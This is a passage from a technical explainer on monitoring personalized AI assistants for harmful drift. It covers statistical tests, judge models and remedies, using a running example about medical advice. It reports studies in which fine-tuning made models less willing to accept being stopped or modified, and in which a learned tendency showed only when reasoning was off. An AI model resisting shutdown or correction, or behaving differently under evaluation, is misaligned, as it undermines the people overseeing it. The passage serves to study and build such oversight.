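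A model can also get this information by asking the user instead of relying on stored memory. When Wu and colleagues let the models ask users about their situation before answering, the average score rose from 2.86 to 3.77, with 2.7 questions per user. But people may not volunteer enough without being asked. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five facts about the user to each question, choosing either facts that professionals considered relevant or facts that people said they would mention. For the most vulnerable users, the safety score rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge that didn't see their full profile.

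These results are consistent with those of PS-Bench because the two benchmarks test different kinds of requests. The requests in PS-Bench are dangerous for anyone, so a memory can do little to make compliance safer and may give the model an excuse to comply. In PENGUIN, the requests are legitimate and the danger depends on who is asking, so a good answer needs information from the user's profile. How much a detector should rely on the reference answer therefore depends on the request. If the reference model refuses a request that would be dangerous for anyone and the personalized model complies, the refusal is a good standard. If the user wants advice about her health, money or relationships, the reference model may lack the most important fact about her situation.

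This distinction isn't enough by itself, though. The woman asks for personal advice in both questions, yet the reference answer was safer about her tablets and more dangerous about ibuprofen. A detector that always treats the reference answer as safer will therefore sometimes flag a personalized answer that is actually the safer of the two.

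## Deciding when a difference counts as drift

Two answers to the same query usually differ a little, even when the same model generated both without any user data. The size of this chance difference is the noise floor. A difference between the personalized and reference answers suggests drift only if it is larger than the noise floor, so a tester has to measure the floor first.

### Comparing the reference model with itself

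The tester runs the reference model on the query several times and measures the difference between each pair of answers. Ten runs give 45 pairs. Suppose a judge model rates differences in risk handling from 0 to 10. If the reference answers about the woman's tablets differ by 1 on average and never by more than 3, a personalized answer that differs from them by 7 stands out. For a vague question about coping with stress, two reference answers might differ by 6, so a difference of 7 would be weak evidence of drift, and each kind of query therefore needs its own floor.

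A change in wording alone shouldn't count as drift, because the same model can word its answer differently each time it gets the same prompt. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0, where a model should always pick the most likely word, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama. Perfect repetition would have given 3% to 5%. At temperature 0.7, nearly every answer was worded differently. The study measured only wording, so it doesn't show how often the advice changed.

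Small changes to the prompt also matter. When Nicholson replaced words with synonyms at temperature 0, GPT-4o mini's figure rose from 24% to 57%. Adding a user's notes also changes the prompt, so part of their effect may be unrelated to their content. Fang and colleagues controlled for this by putting filler words, blank space or punctuation before the question. They sorted each step of a model's written reasoning into one of 11 categories of values, such as kinds of harm prevention, and measured how far the sequence of categories moved. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the meaningless text raised this measure 11% above the noise floor, not a statistically significant increase. Telling the model about a major event in the user's life, such as a bereavement, raised it by 78%.

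*SYMBOLICDRIFT*, which appears to be an earlier account of the same framework, reports that one irrelevant line about the user raised reasoning drift 20% to 80% above each model's noise floor. If two runs without user data differ by 0.40 on average, runs with and without that line would differ by 0.48 to 0.72. Because the line was irrelevant, any effect was unwanted. A relevant note, such as the one about the woman's kidneys, should change a good answer by more than the noise floor. Fang and colleagues therefore treat their results as signals of risk rather than direct evidence of harm.

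An effect can be clear on average but hard to see in one answer. On one of Fang and colleagues' measures, facts about the user raised drift by 0.35 to 0.98 standard deviations, depending on the model and the fact. If the scores follow a normal distribution with equal spread, a comparison involving user data would score higher than a comparison of two runs without it only 60% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That difference is plenty of evidence over the 422 questions in their benchmark, but almost none for a single query.

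### One bad answer, or a changed model

A drift check involves two decisions. The system has to judge whether a particular answer is bad enough to act on, using only that answer and a few reference answers. It also has to judge whether this user's model has changed, and for that it can use many queries over several weeks.

Whether a model has drifted and whether its answers are good are separate questions. A drifted model can still give mostly good answers, and when a personalized model gets a question wrong, the reference model might have got it wrong too.

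### How many flagged answers are really harmful

Suppose 1% of personalized answers are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers:

- 100 are harmful, and the detector flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are not harmful, and the detector flags 495 of them.

Only 90 of the 585 flags are right, or about 15%. The detector isn't especially bad. There are 99 times as many harmless answers as harmful ones, so even a low error rate on the harmless ones produces most of the flags. In general:

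share of flags that are right = r·c / (r·c + (1 − r)·w)

Here r is the share of answers that are harmful, c is the share of harmful answers that the detector catches, and w is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags.

A second check with the same error rates helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The system can run it only on the 585 flagged answers and keep the flags that it confirms. It would confirm 81 of the 90 correct flags and about 25 of the 495 wrong ones, so about 77% of the remaining flags would be right. The price is that the two checks together catch only 81% of the harmful answers instead of 90%. Both results depend on how common harmful answers are:

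| Harmful answers | Flags that are right, one check | Flags that are right, two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 24% |
| 1% | 15% | 77% |
| 10% | 67% | 97% |

Running the same judge model again is not an independent check. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), a judge labeled the same 600 replies twice, and 98.5% of the labels matched. A judge that consistent will repeat nearly all of its mistakes, so the share of correct flags will stay close to 15%.

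Two different judges can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same reference answer. For example, both would wrongly flag the warning about the woman's kidneys. A second check would be more independent if it used the relevant facts about her instead of the reference answer.

### Testing for a change as the queries come in

Each time a provider repeats a standard statistical test to check whether a user's model has changed, it adds another chance of a false alarm. This happens, for example, if the provider tests all the data so far every day and raises an alarm when the result is significant at the 5% level. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated an ordinary test at the 5% level after every new observation, using a moving window of recent data. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams in which nothing had changed.

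Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, developed a test that a provider can check after every prompt without this problem. It treats evidence of a change as winnings from a series of bets, starting with a stake W of 1:

1. Send the same prompt to both models and give each answer a score from 0 to 1 for some behaviour, such as toxicity. Call the scores b and b′.
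2. Use a small neural network, φ, to bet on how the scores differ. The network has learned only from earlier prompts, so it can't adjust its bet to the result.
3. Multiply the stake by S = (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε), where ε is the amount of change the tester is willing to tolerate.
4. If the stake reaches 1/α, stop and report a change. For a false-alarm rate α of 5%, the target is 20.
5. Otherwise, train the network on the new scores as well and go on to the next prompt.

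If the two models behave alike, no betting strategy can make the stake grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α, no matter how long the test runs or how often anyone checks it. If the models differ and the network learns how, the stake multiplies. With no tolerance, a steady gain of 3% per prompt would take the stake past 20 after 102 prompts, while a gain of 1% would need 302 prompts. Real gains vary from prompt to prompt, but the example shows why smaller changes take more prompts to detect.

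The tolerance ε works like a fee on each bet. At ε = 0.0038, the fee is about 0.4% per prompt, so with the 1% gain, the test would need 488 prompts instead of 302. Richter and colleagues chose 0.0038 because it was the distance they measured between Llama 3 8B and the same model with different sampling settings. In a drift check, the provider could similarly choose ε by measuring the effect of irrelevant notes.

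In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues trained away the safety behaviour of three open models and tested whether the answers had become more toxic. They saved ten versions of each model during training. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected nearly 80% of the changes even in the versions closest to the original, using up to 2,000 prompts. Detecting changes in more distant versions took fewer prompts. When they compared the original models with themselves, false alarms stayed below 5%. In a separate test of translation quality, 100 prompts were nearly always enough to tell Llama 3 8B from a much better translator.

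These experiments used old models. The limit on false alarms follows from the mathematics whichever model is used, but detection rates depend on the model and on how well the scores capture the behaviour. Richter and colleagues also warn that the test isn't designed to find a change that appears only in rare, isolated cases.

The test can miss drift caused by personalization because it compares the overall distribution of scores, not the change on each prompt. Suppose a judge gives the reference answers safety scores of 0.9 for the tablets and 0.2 for ibuprofen, and gives the personalized answers 0.2 and 0.9. The test would find no difference, because both models have the same two scores, even though the score for each prompt changed sharply. Running the test on the difference in safety for each prompt, or on each subject separately, would avoid this. The test also detects improvements, so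 someone still has to check whether the scores rose or fell.

### Live queries or fixed test questions

Few users ask enough relevant questions for such a test. Jain and colleagues collected chats from students, who averaged 90 queries each in two weeks. If one query in ten concerned health, a test that needed 300 health queries would take about 15 months. The model's memory of the user would have changed many times by then, so the early results would no longer describe the current model.

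Differences in rare harms are even harder to detect. Kaplan calculates that a test needs about 4,000 independent replies from each model to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% with an 80% chance of success. At 90 queries every two weeks, one user would need about 20 months to generate that many replies, even if every query were relevant.

Alternatively, the provider can keep a fixed set of test questions and run them on each user's model. It can then ask 300 health questions in an afternoon. It can choose questions with known correct answers, so a difference also shows which model is wrong. Repeating the questions next month will show whether anything has changed. Because the reference answers contain no user data, the provider can generate them once for each version of the shared model and use them for everyone.

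Fixed questions may miss what matters to this user. A general question about blood pressure tablets might not cause the system to retrieve the woman's note about natural remedies, while her own wording would. Test questions also lack the messages that lead up to a real query. A provider could write questions for common combinations of illness and preference, but it will never cover them all. It also has to run the questions on a copy of the assistant's memory of her, or the assistant may store 300 health questions as new facts about her.

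It makes sense to use fixed questions to decide whether the model has changed and live queries to catch particular bad answers. Live queries can also improve the fixed set. If several users with kidney disease get unusual answers about painkillers, the provider can add that question to the fixed set for all users.

An outside tester can use a much smaller set of prompts to check whether the provider has replaced the shared model. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that repeats five specially selected prompts and compares the replies with stored samples. The paper puts the average cost of hourly checks at $0.52 per model connection per year. The tester can use these checks to tell when old reference answers are out of date. They would be of little use on a personalized model, whose answers are supposed to change, because they don't show whether a change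 is harmful.

### An instrument with known sensitivity

If a provider replays its questions and finds no drift, it needs to know how much drift could have gone undetected. Kaplan built a set of test questions with this in mind, borrowing the method laboratories use to check a scale. The method is to take two readings of the same object, then weigh objects of known weight, and then calculate the smallest difference the scale can detect.

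The questions measure what he calls disposition, meaning a model's stable tendencies. Thirty questions test whether a model declines to gain more resources or influence than its task needs, and another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question comes in six wordings. Another 35 questions are harmful requests that the model should refuse. A judge model decides whether each answer is acceptable, and drift is the change in the percentage of acceptable answers.

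For the null test, every version of a model answered all the questions twice. The true difference between the two rounds is zero, so any measured difference is noise. On the questions about self-interest, the rounds typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% intervals wrongly excluded zero for 2 of 40 versions, which matches the 5% expected by chance.

To create drift of known strength, Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that was subtly harmful. He compared each result with the same model trained only on correct answers, so that the effects of training in general would cancel out. These are the changes in acceptable answers about self-interest, in percentage points:

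| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning off | Qwen, reasoning on | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 | 0.0 | not tested |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 | not tested |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 | −30.6 |

On the questions about self-interest, drift had to reach about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points in the other conditions, to be detected 80% of the time. The 4.7-point drop in the first row was therefore too small to detect reliably. On the 35 harmful requests, drift had to reach 11 to 23 points.

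Most of the noise came from the randomness of the models' answers, and the judge contributed only 2% to 16%. More questions would therefore improve the measurement more than a better judge would, but halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions. Kaplan also gives a bound for each negative result. With reasoning on, for example, the Qwen model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of the one trained on correct answers.

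That bound applies only with reasoning on. The same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off, so writing out its reasoning kept Qwen from showing a tendency it had learned. A provider that tests user adapters with long reasoning but serves quick answers without it could miss most of the drift, so it should test both settings. This result comes from one small reasoning model, and larger ones may differ.

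There is less evidence about memory. Kaplan put 100 harmful medical exchanges in the unmodified Qwen's prompt, and its answers about self-interest stayed within 2.5 points of those it gave after 100 correct exchanges. He ran this test only with reasoning on, and old exchanges about other people's illnesses are not much like notes about the user. The question sets also don't measure what matters most for a drift check, since the woman's notes are unlikely to make the assistant seek power. A provider can take the procedure from the study and apply it to questions about facts and risk.

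Kaplan argues that the judge needn't be more capable than the model, because constant biases cancel when it scores both versions. This holds less well for personalization. If a judge gives warmer answers higher scores and the user's notes make the answers warmer, the bias will raise the personalized model's scores and could hide a loss of safety.

### Checking many users at once

A false-alarm rate of 5% is tolerable for one user, but a provider that tests a million users' models may get up to 50,000 false alarms even if none of the models has drifted.

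The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. With the betting test, the stake would then have to reach 20 million instead of 20. Because winnings multiply, the number of prompts needed grows much more slowly than the target. With a steady gain of 3% per prompt, the stake reaches 20 million after 569 prompts, compared with 102 for the original target. The increase still makes the test even harder to run on one user's live queries.

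Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm, which is stricter than most providers need. Fang and colleagues tested many user attributes and used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. If a provider set that share at 10%, on average about nine in ten flagged users would have a model that had really changed. That guarantee would probably be more useful to staff who review the flagged cases.

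Another option is to pool users, but pooling everyone can hide drift. Li simulated a drop in quality on only one topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that combined all topics never did, even when a strong judge scored 30% of the answers. Similarly, in a preliminary run by Kaplan, the average over seven dispositions showed no significant change, although acceptable answers about self-interest had fallen by about 18 points.

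A provider could instead pool questions from users whose memories have something in common, such as a note about distrusting doctors. Together, these users might ask hundreds of health questions in an hour, enough for a sequential test. The result would show that such notes tend to cause drift, but the provider would still have to test the woman's own model to find out whether it had drifted.

### Slow change

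A fixed reference can help reveal gradual change that day-to-day comparisons hide, but an alarm that considers each result alone can still miss a small, persistent difference. Suppose a provider replays its questions every week, and the woman's model now leaves out a needed warning 2 percentage points more often than the reference model. An alarm that requires a 5-point difference in a single week may never go off.

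A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small differences until they are large enough to notice:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is this week's difference and k is an allowance for noise. If x is 2 every week and k is 1, the sum grows by 1 a week and reaches an alarm level of 10 in the tenth week. If there is no drift, most weeks subtract from the sum and it stays near zero. A lower alarm level catches drift sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes monitoring language models in general as this trade-off between false alarms and delay.

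The provider can set the alarm level using data without drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) does this for CUSUM and four other detectors, which track the average of the last 10, 20 or 30 turns of a conversation. It uses the most sensitive setting that keeps false alarms within a chosen limit, and counts a change as detected if the alarm comes within 33 turns. A user who asks nine health questions every two weeks would take more than seven weeks to ask 33, and she could have stopped taking her tablets long before the alarm.

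Scores can also shift because the judge model changes. If a new version of the judge is stricter about missing warnings, the gap between the personalized and reference answers may widen even though neither model has changed. Li guards against this with a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. The current judge rescores them at regular intervals. Because the answers never change, a shift in their scores can only come from the judge. In 60 runs with an updated judge, the method always detected the change and never attributed it to the product. When Li gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt instead, the method identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs.

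### What the checks cost

Checking every live query requires a second answer, which roughly doubles the text the provider has to generate. Measuring the noise floor for each query would multiply that amount again, and the judge's work is additional.

Checking a random 5% of queries takes far less compute than checking all of them, but gives one user little protection. If she receives three harmful answers, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. If the detector catches 90% of the harmful answers it checks, the chance of catching at least one is about 13%. To have a 90% chance of including at least one of the three in the sample, the provider would have to check 54% of her queries.

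The same sample works much better for detecting drift across all of the provider's users. If 10,000 users each receive three harmful answers, a 5% sample will contain about 1,500 of those answers, enough for the provider to see that there is a problem and which subjects it affects.

Choosing queries by risk can protect individuals with a similar amount of checking. Suppose that one query in ten concerns health or money and retrieves a note on the same subject, and that these queries produce 80% of the harmful answers. If 1% of all answers are harmful, then 8% of the answers to these queries are harmful. The detector from the earlier example would catch 72% of all harmful answers while checking a tenth of the queries, and about 61% of its flags would be correct instead of 15%. The 80% figure is hypothetical, but it fits the pattern that Guo and colleagues found.

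The provider can also save on judging. Li used a cheap judge on every answer and a strong judge, which cost eight times as much per call, on a sample. The sampling rate rose as evidence of a problem accumulated:

sampling rate = π₀ + (1 − π₀) × (evidence so far / evidence needed for an alarm)

With a minimum rate π₀ of 5%, the strong judge would score about half of the answers once the evidence was halfway to an alarm. In tests on a decline limited to one topic, this sampling cost 21% to 28% as much as using the strong judge every time, but it took longer to detect the decline. These figures cover only judging. Generating reference answers would add to the cost of a drift check, so the check would save the most if the sampling rate also determined when to generate one.

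Replaying a fixed set of questions every month can require more answers than answering all of a user's live queries a second time. A set of 30 questions in six wordings, each answered twice, requires 360 answers per user, while the students in the study by Jain and colleagues asked fewer than 200 questions a month. A provider could run the full set only after a user's memory has changed substantially or a sample of her live queries has shown some evidence of drift.

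## What to do with a flagged answer

In the running example, the detector has flagged both the plan for stopping the blood pressure tablets and the warning against ibuprofen. The system now has five main options for what to show the woman, and each has a possible drawback.

| Response | Question about the tablets | Question about ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|
| Send the reference answer | She reads that she should talk to her prescriber. | She reads that ibuprofen is usually fine, and the kidney warning disappears. |
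| Rewrite the personalized answer | She gets the safe advice in an answer that still addresses her wish to take less medication. | She keeps the warning if the rewriter has the note about her kidneys. |
| Show both answers | She may choose the plan she hoped for. | She has to choose between "usually yes" and "better not". |
| Remove the memory responsible | The plan disappears if the system finds the right notes. | The kidney note caused the difference, so the warning disappears with it. |
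| Ask a human reviewer | A reviewer with medical knowledge can stop the plan. | The reviewer can approve the warning, but only after reading about her illness. |

### Replacing the answer, rewriting it or showing both

Automatic replacement takes almost no extra computation, because the system has already generated the reference answer. It works for the tablets, but for ibuprofen it would remove the assistant's kidney warning for her without her ever knowing there was one.

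Replacing a flagged answer with the reference model's answer can also discard evidence. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how models use what they remember from earlier conversations. In one case, a user likes an AI model called Atlas because it is familiar, but the evidence shows that another model, Boreal, summarizes financial reports more accurately. If that evidence came up in an earlier chat, a reference model without memory has neither the preference nor the evidence, so its recommendation is a guess.

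Rewriting keeps more of the personalized answer. A model receives both answers and the relevant facts about the user, and corrects only the points that triggered the flag. In the tablets example, it could keep the sentence about her wish to rely less on medication, delete the two-week plan and add the referral to her prescriber. This takes another model call, and the rewriting model can make its own mistakes. If it is told to treat the reference answer as correct, it will delete the kidney warning too.

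Showing both answers is reasonable when the user can judge them herself, for example when she is choosing camera equipment. But she asked about the tablets because she didn't know the answer, and she hoped to hear that she could stop. A label such as "this answer takes your kidney disease into account" would help her when she asks about ibuprofen. For the tablets, the label "this answer takes your preference for natural remedies into account" could make the dangerous answer more attractive.

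A human reviewer can tell the two cases apart, but only by reading the user's notes, which exposes private conversations to a stranger. Review is also slow. With the detector from the earlier example, reviewers would have to read 585 of every 10,000 answers while users waited.

### Finding the memory responsible

To find the note behind a flagged answer, the system can remove the retrieved notes one at a time:

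1. Keep the exact set of notes that the software retrieved for the original query.
2. Remove one note, run the query again and compare the new answer with the reference answer.
3. Put the note back, remove the next one and repeat.
4. If the difference disappears only when a particular note is missing, that note is probably responsible.

The first step avoids changing two things at once. If the system deletes a note from the user's memory and repeats the search, the search may return another note in its place, and the new answer will then reflect both the deletion and the replacement.

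Answers vary by chance, so one run per note isn't enough. Searching ten notes with 20 answers each requires 200 answers, so a provider would probably reserve the search for serious flags.

The method works well in the ibuprofen example. Removing the kidney note makes the warning disappear, so the note caused the difference between the two answers. But the note did no harm. It protects the user, and a system that automatically suppressed every note it found this way would suppress this one too.

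For the tablets, the method can fail completely. Suppose that her distrust of doctors and her preference for natural remedies are each enough to produce the plan:

| Notes given to the model | Answer about the tablets |
|---|---|
| All three notes | Plan for stopping |
| All except the distrust of doctors | Plan for stopping |
| All except the preference for natural remedies | Plan for stopping |
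| All except the kidney disease | Plan for stopping |
| Only the kidney disease | Talk to the prescriber |

Either of the two notes produces the plan alone, so removing just one doesn't change the answer, and the search finds no responsible note. Starting with no notes and adding one at a time would solve this case.

Adding notes fails when two notes produce the plan only in combination. The original method still works, because removing either note makes the plan disappear, although neither is harmful alone. Both methods fail for some combinations. Suppose the assistant has also stored her belief that hawthorn extract lowered her blood pressure, and any two of the three notes about her attitude to medicine are enough to produce the plan. The plan remains when one note is removed, because the other two are still there, and adding only one note doesn't produce it.

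Testing every pair would reveal this, but the number of tests grows quickly. With ten notes, there are 10 single notes to remove, 45 pairs, and 1,024 possible sets. Removing notes in groups by subject, such as everything about her attitude to medicine, takes fewer tests.

Results from Xiang and colleagues suggest that notes do interact. In one task, a user changes a preference and the model has to follow the new one. With Qwen3-8B and the memory system Mem0, accuracy was 53% when the software retrieved only the new preference and 26% when it retrieved both. The two figures come from different questions, so the old preference may not explain the whole gap.

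Once the system finds a harmful note, it can leave the note out of the flagged answer or delete it permanently. Deleting it loses more, because a user's preference for natural remedies may be harmless and useful when she asks about hand cream.

Filtering out irrelevant notes before the model answers does not replace this search. Ning and colleagues tested a filter in which the model rechecks each retrieved memory and discards any it considers irrelevant. On PersistBench, a test of memory misuse, sycophantic failure rates were between 77% and 82% without the filter, and the filter lowered them by at most 5 percentage points. The memories that encourage sycophancy are often relevant, so a relevance filter keeps them. With three of the five memory systems, answers also failed to use helpful memories more often when the filter was on, with failure rates rising from 1% to 5%, from 2% to 9% and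 from 3% to 8%.

An adapter has no separate notes to remove. Detaching it removes everything the model learned about the user, so the model gives the reference answer again.

### Removing the shift in the model's activations

A provider can also leave the notes in the prompt and correct their effect inside the model. Sun and colleagues developed Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS) to do this. It uses their factuality probe, whose output p̂ estimates the probability that the user's data are distorting a fact. FPPS then changes h′, the activation with the user's data, in one of three ways.

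Hard removal subtracts the whole shift v that the user's data caused, but only if p̂ reaches a cut-off τ:

h̃ = h′ − v if p̂ ≥ τ, and h̃ = h′ otherwise

Subtracting v restores the reference model's activation at that layer.

Soft steering makes a gradual change to every answer:

h̃ = h′ + γ(p̂ − 0.5)s

Here γ sets the strength and s is a fixed direction. To find s, Sun and colleagues averaged the activations for factual questions that the model answered correctly without user data, then subtracted the average for personal questions that it answered correctly only with that data. If p̂ is 0.9, the formula adds 0.4γs, which moves the activation toward the factual questions. If p̂ is 0.2, it subtracts 0.3γs, which strengthens the influence of the user's data.

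The mixed version uses soft steering when p̂ is below τ and hard removal when it isn't.

Sun and colleagues tested all three on PFQABench, their set of personal and factual questions. These are the percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B with PAG, the method that gives the model a profile summary and a past chat:

| Correction | Personal questions | Factual questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
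| None | 47.2 | 17.2 | 32.2 |
| Hard removal | 37.6 | 80.8 | 59.2 |
| Soft steering | 48.4 | 20.8 | 34.6 |
| Mixed | 46.4 | 75.2 | 60.8 |

Hard removal corrected most of the factual errors but lost 9.6 points on personal questions, presumably because the probe sometimes removed data that the model needed. Soft steering lost nothing on personal questions but corrected few factual errors. The mixed version kept most of hard removal's factual gain and most of soft steering's advantage on personal questions. Its factual score was 5.6 points below hard removal's, a gap not much larger than the reported variation in either score.

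In this comparison, gating (deciding when to remove the user's data) seems to matter more than making a small correction everywhere. The large factual gains appear only in the two versions that can remove the shift completely. The quality of the gate also matters. The mixed version averaged 17.2% with a random predictor in place of the probe, which was worse than no correction, and 42.4% with the trained probe and a random steering direction.

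The mixed version also did better than hard removal on personal questions in other tests. Across three models and four personalization methods, hard removal lowered scores on these questions by 1.2 to 10.0 points, while the mixed version lowered them by at most 3.6.

Unlike the questions in PFQABench, the ibuprofen question needs both general knowledge and the user's data. If the probe reached the cut-off on that question, hard removal would also subtract the effect of the kidney disease, because v combines the effects of all her notes.

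FPPS also requires access to the model's activations, and a company that builds an assistant on another firm's closed model usually doesn't have it. Calculating v exactly requires running the model a second time without the user's data.

### Warning the model about its memories

A developer without access to activations can still change the instructions. Xiang and colleagues tested two simple versions of this with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In one, they reminded the model to use memory only when appropriate. In the other, they asked "Are you sure?" after the model had answered.

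Their benchmark has five tasks. The model must:

- answer factual questions without treating a preference as evidence
- apply a preference only in the situations it belongs to
- follow evidence when it conflicts with a preference
- follow an updated preference instead of the old one
- use a preference when the user wants a personal answer

The table shows how each instruction changed average accuracy, in percentage points, when the model had the full conversation or memories from one of three systems:

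| What the model received | Reminder | "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | +5.2 | −26.9 |
| Mem0 memories | −1.2 | −18.6 |
| A-Mem memories | −1.3 | −27.7 |
| LightMem memories | −5.5 | −9.9 |

The reminder improved accuracy when evidence conflicted with a preference, by 31.6 points with the full conversation. But it lowered accuracy by 13 to 21 points when the user wanted a personal answer, because the model then used its memories too little.

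Asking "Are you sure?" did more damage. Accuracy also fell by 22 to 46 points on the personal tasks, where following the memory is correct. Xiang and colleagues conclude that the question reinforces answers shaped by memory instead of making the model reconsider its use of memory. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only repeated its first answer would keep the same accuracy. The question must also have led the model to change correct answers. Whatever the cause, a system shouldn't respond to a flag by asking the personalized model to confirm its answer.

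Ning and colleagues had much better results with a longer warning. They told the model that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions, and that it should assess the question as a neutral observer. With the same model and benchmark, average accuracy rose by 16 to 20 points across five memory systems.

The comparison may exaggerate that gain. For two memory systems, all five of Ning and colleagues' scores without a remedy are identical to those in *MemSyco-Bench*, so the team may have reused the older results. If their new tests used a different prompt, part of the gain could come from the prompt. Every remedy they tried raised accuracy on the personal tasks, usually by a lot. Just sorting the memories under subject headings raised it by 19 to 41 points.

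Guo and colleagues tried a more targeted warning on PS-Bench, their set of harmful requests. Their method first looks for retrieved memories that could make the request seem legitimate. It then leaves those memories in place and adds a short reminder not to use personal information to justify, soften or normalize a dangerous request. They tested it with GPT-4o mini and three memory systems. The recall score measures how closely the model's answers about past conversations match the correct ones:

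| Memory system | Harmful answers before (%) | Harmful answers after (%) | Recall score before | Recall score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 28.7 | 19.6 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| MemU | 28.5 | 19.4 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| A-Mem | 29.7 | 24.1 | 30.0 | 24.4 |

With MemOS and MemU, the reminder brought the rate below the 23.1% measured without memory and barely affected recall. With A-Mem, it helped less and recall fell by almost a fifth.

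Guo and colleagues see the improvement as evidence of intent legitimation. But two of the rates fell below the rate without memory, so the reminder probably also made the model more careful in general. Giving the same reminder to a model without memory would show how much of the improvement comes from this general caution.

The method doesn't need a reference answer, but checking the memories adds a step before the model replies, probably another model call. In principle, the reminder also suits both of the woman's questions. It forbids using her notes to make advice less strict, which rules out the plan for stopping the tablets, but it allows the kidney warning, which makes the advice stricter. PS-Bench contains only harmful requests, so it doesn't test whether the reminder works this way for ordinary medical questions.

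### Deciding what each memory may affect

MemAdapter, the method that Ning and colleagues developed, gives the model separate instructions for each memory. It has three steps:

1. Counterfactual induction. The model imagines different tasks in which a memory might come up, and works out what the memory could support in each. Her preference for natural remedies could guide a choice of herbal tea, but it isn't evidence about whether a drug is necessary.
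2. Context-aware reflection. The model considers the actual query and the available evidence, then writes an instruction for each memory. The instruction states which parts of the answer the memory may affect, how strongly, and which conclusions it can't justify.
3. Evidence-based reasoning. The model writes the answer along with a private record of the source for each main part. It checks that the sources support those parts and that the answer follows the instructions, and then sends the answer without the record.

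For the ibuprofen question, the second step should let the kidney disease affect the choice of painkiller. For the question about the tablets, it should let her preference affect the tone and the diet suggestions but not the advice about stopping them.

On MemSyco-Bench with GPT-5.6 Sol, MemAdapter raised average accuracy with all five memory systems but had mixed effects on the personal tasks:

| Memory system | Average before (%) | Average after (%) | Personal tasks before (%) | Personal tasks after (%) |
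|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chat excerpts | 85.4 | 88.6 | 75.7 | 70.7 |
| A-Mem | 85.8 | 89.0 | 79.7 | 70.7 |
| Mem0 | 64.5 | 87.1 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| LightMem | 46.9 | 86.9 | 69.7 | 73.0 |
| MemoryBank | 77.4 | 87.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 |

The largest gains are hard to explain. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and LightMem, MemAdapter raised accuracy on conflicts between evidence and preferences from 4.3% to 97.0%. Yet Xiang and colleagues found that LightMem retrieved the preference without the evidence in 89% of these cases, and MemAdapter doesn't change what LightMem retrieves. Either the evidence reached the model another way, or the judge accepted answers that didn't use it.

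A fairer comparison is with a model that also gets three calls but uses them for ordinary reflection, without imagining other tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and raw chat excerpts, this simpler method scored 84.2% and MemAdapter scored 89.9%. With A-Mem, the scores were 85.8% and 90.5%. Both methods scored far above the 70% to 72% reported without a remedy, so much of MemAdapter's gain may come from having the model reflect at all.

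On PersistBench, MemAdapter reduced the sycophantic failure rate over three attempts from 77–82% to 51–59%. No other remedy reduced it as much, but the model still failed in more than half of cases. The rate of failures to use helpful memories changed by at most 3 percentage points with four memory systems, but rose from 3% to 9% with LightMem.

MemAdapter takes about three model calls per answer, instead of the usual one. A provider could reduce the delay by running the first step when it stores a memory, since that step doesn't depend on the query. The provider could also use MemAdapter only on flagged answers. With 585 flags per 10,000 answers, that would add about 1,755 calls, compared with 20,000 if it used MemAdapter for every answer.

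### Giving the reference model the medical facts

Before the system replaces or rewrites a flagged answer about health, it can run the reference model again with the medical facts from the user's notes but without her opinions. This requires generating one more answer per flag. In the ibuprofen example, the reference model would now have the note about her kidney disease and should also advise against the drug. The two answers would then agree, and the system could send the personalized answer unchanged.

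Her kidney disease gives the reference model no reason to approve her plan to stop the tablets, so the two answers would still differ. The system could then rewrite the answer to say that wanting to take less medication makes sense, but her readings may be normal because the tablets are working. Her prescriber can tell her whether a lower dose would be safe, and her kidney disease is another reason not to stop without asking.

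This solution depends on accurate notes. If the assistant never stored her kidney disease, neither model can warn her about ibuprofen. If a note wrongly records that her doctor agreed she could stop the tablets, both models may approve the plan, and the answer won't be flagged. The system should therefore refer her to her prescriber whenever she asks about stopping a prescribed drug, even if her notes suggest this is unnecessary.

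## Capping how strongly a model adapts

A cap on adaptation strength limits in advance how far the user's data can change any answer. Unlike the responses to a flagged answer, it also applies to harmful answers that the detector misses. Developers can apply a cap to the memories the model receives, the probabilities it computes for each word, its weights or its internal activations. Any of these caps can also limit changes that the user wants.

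### Limiting which memories the model receives

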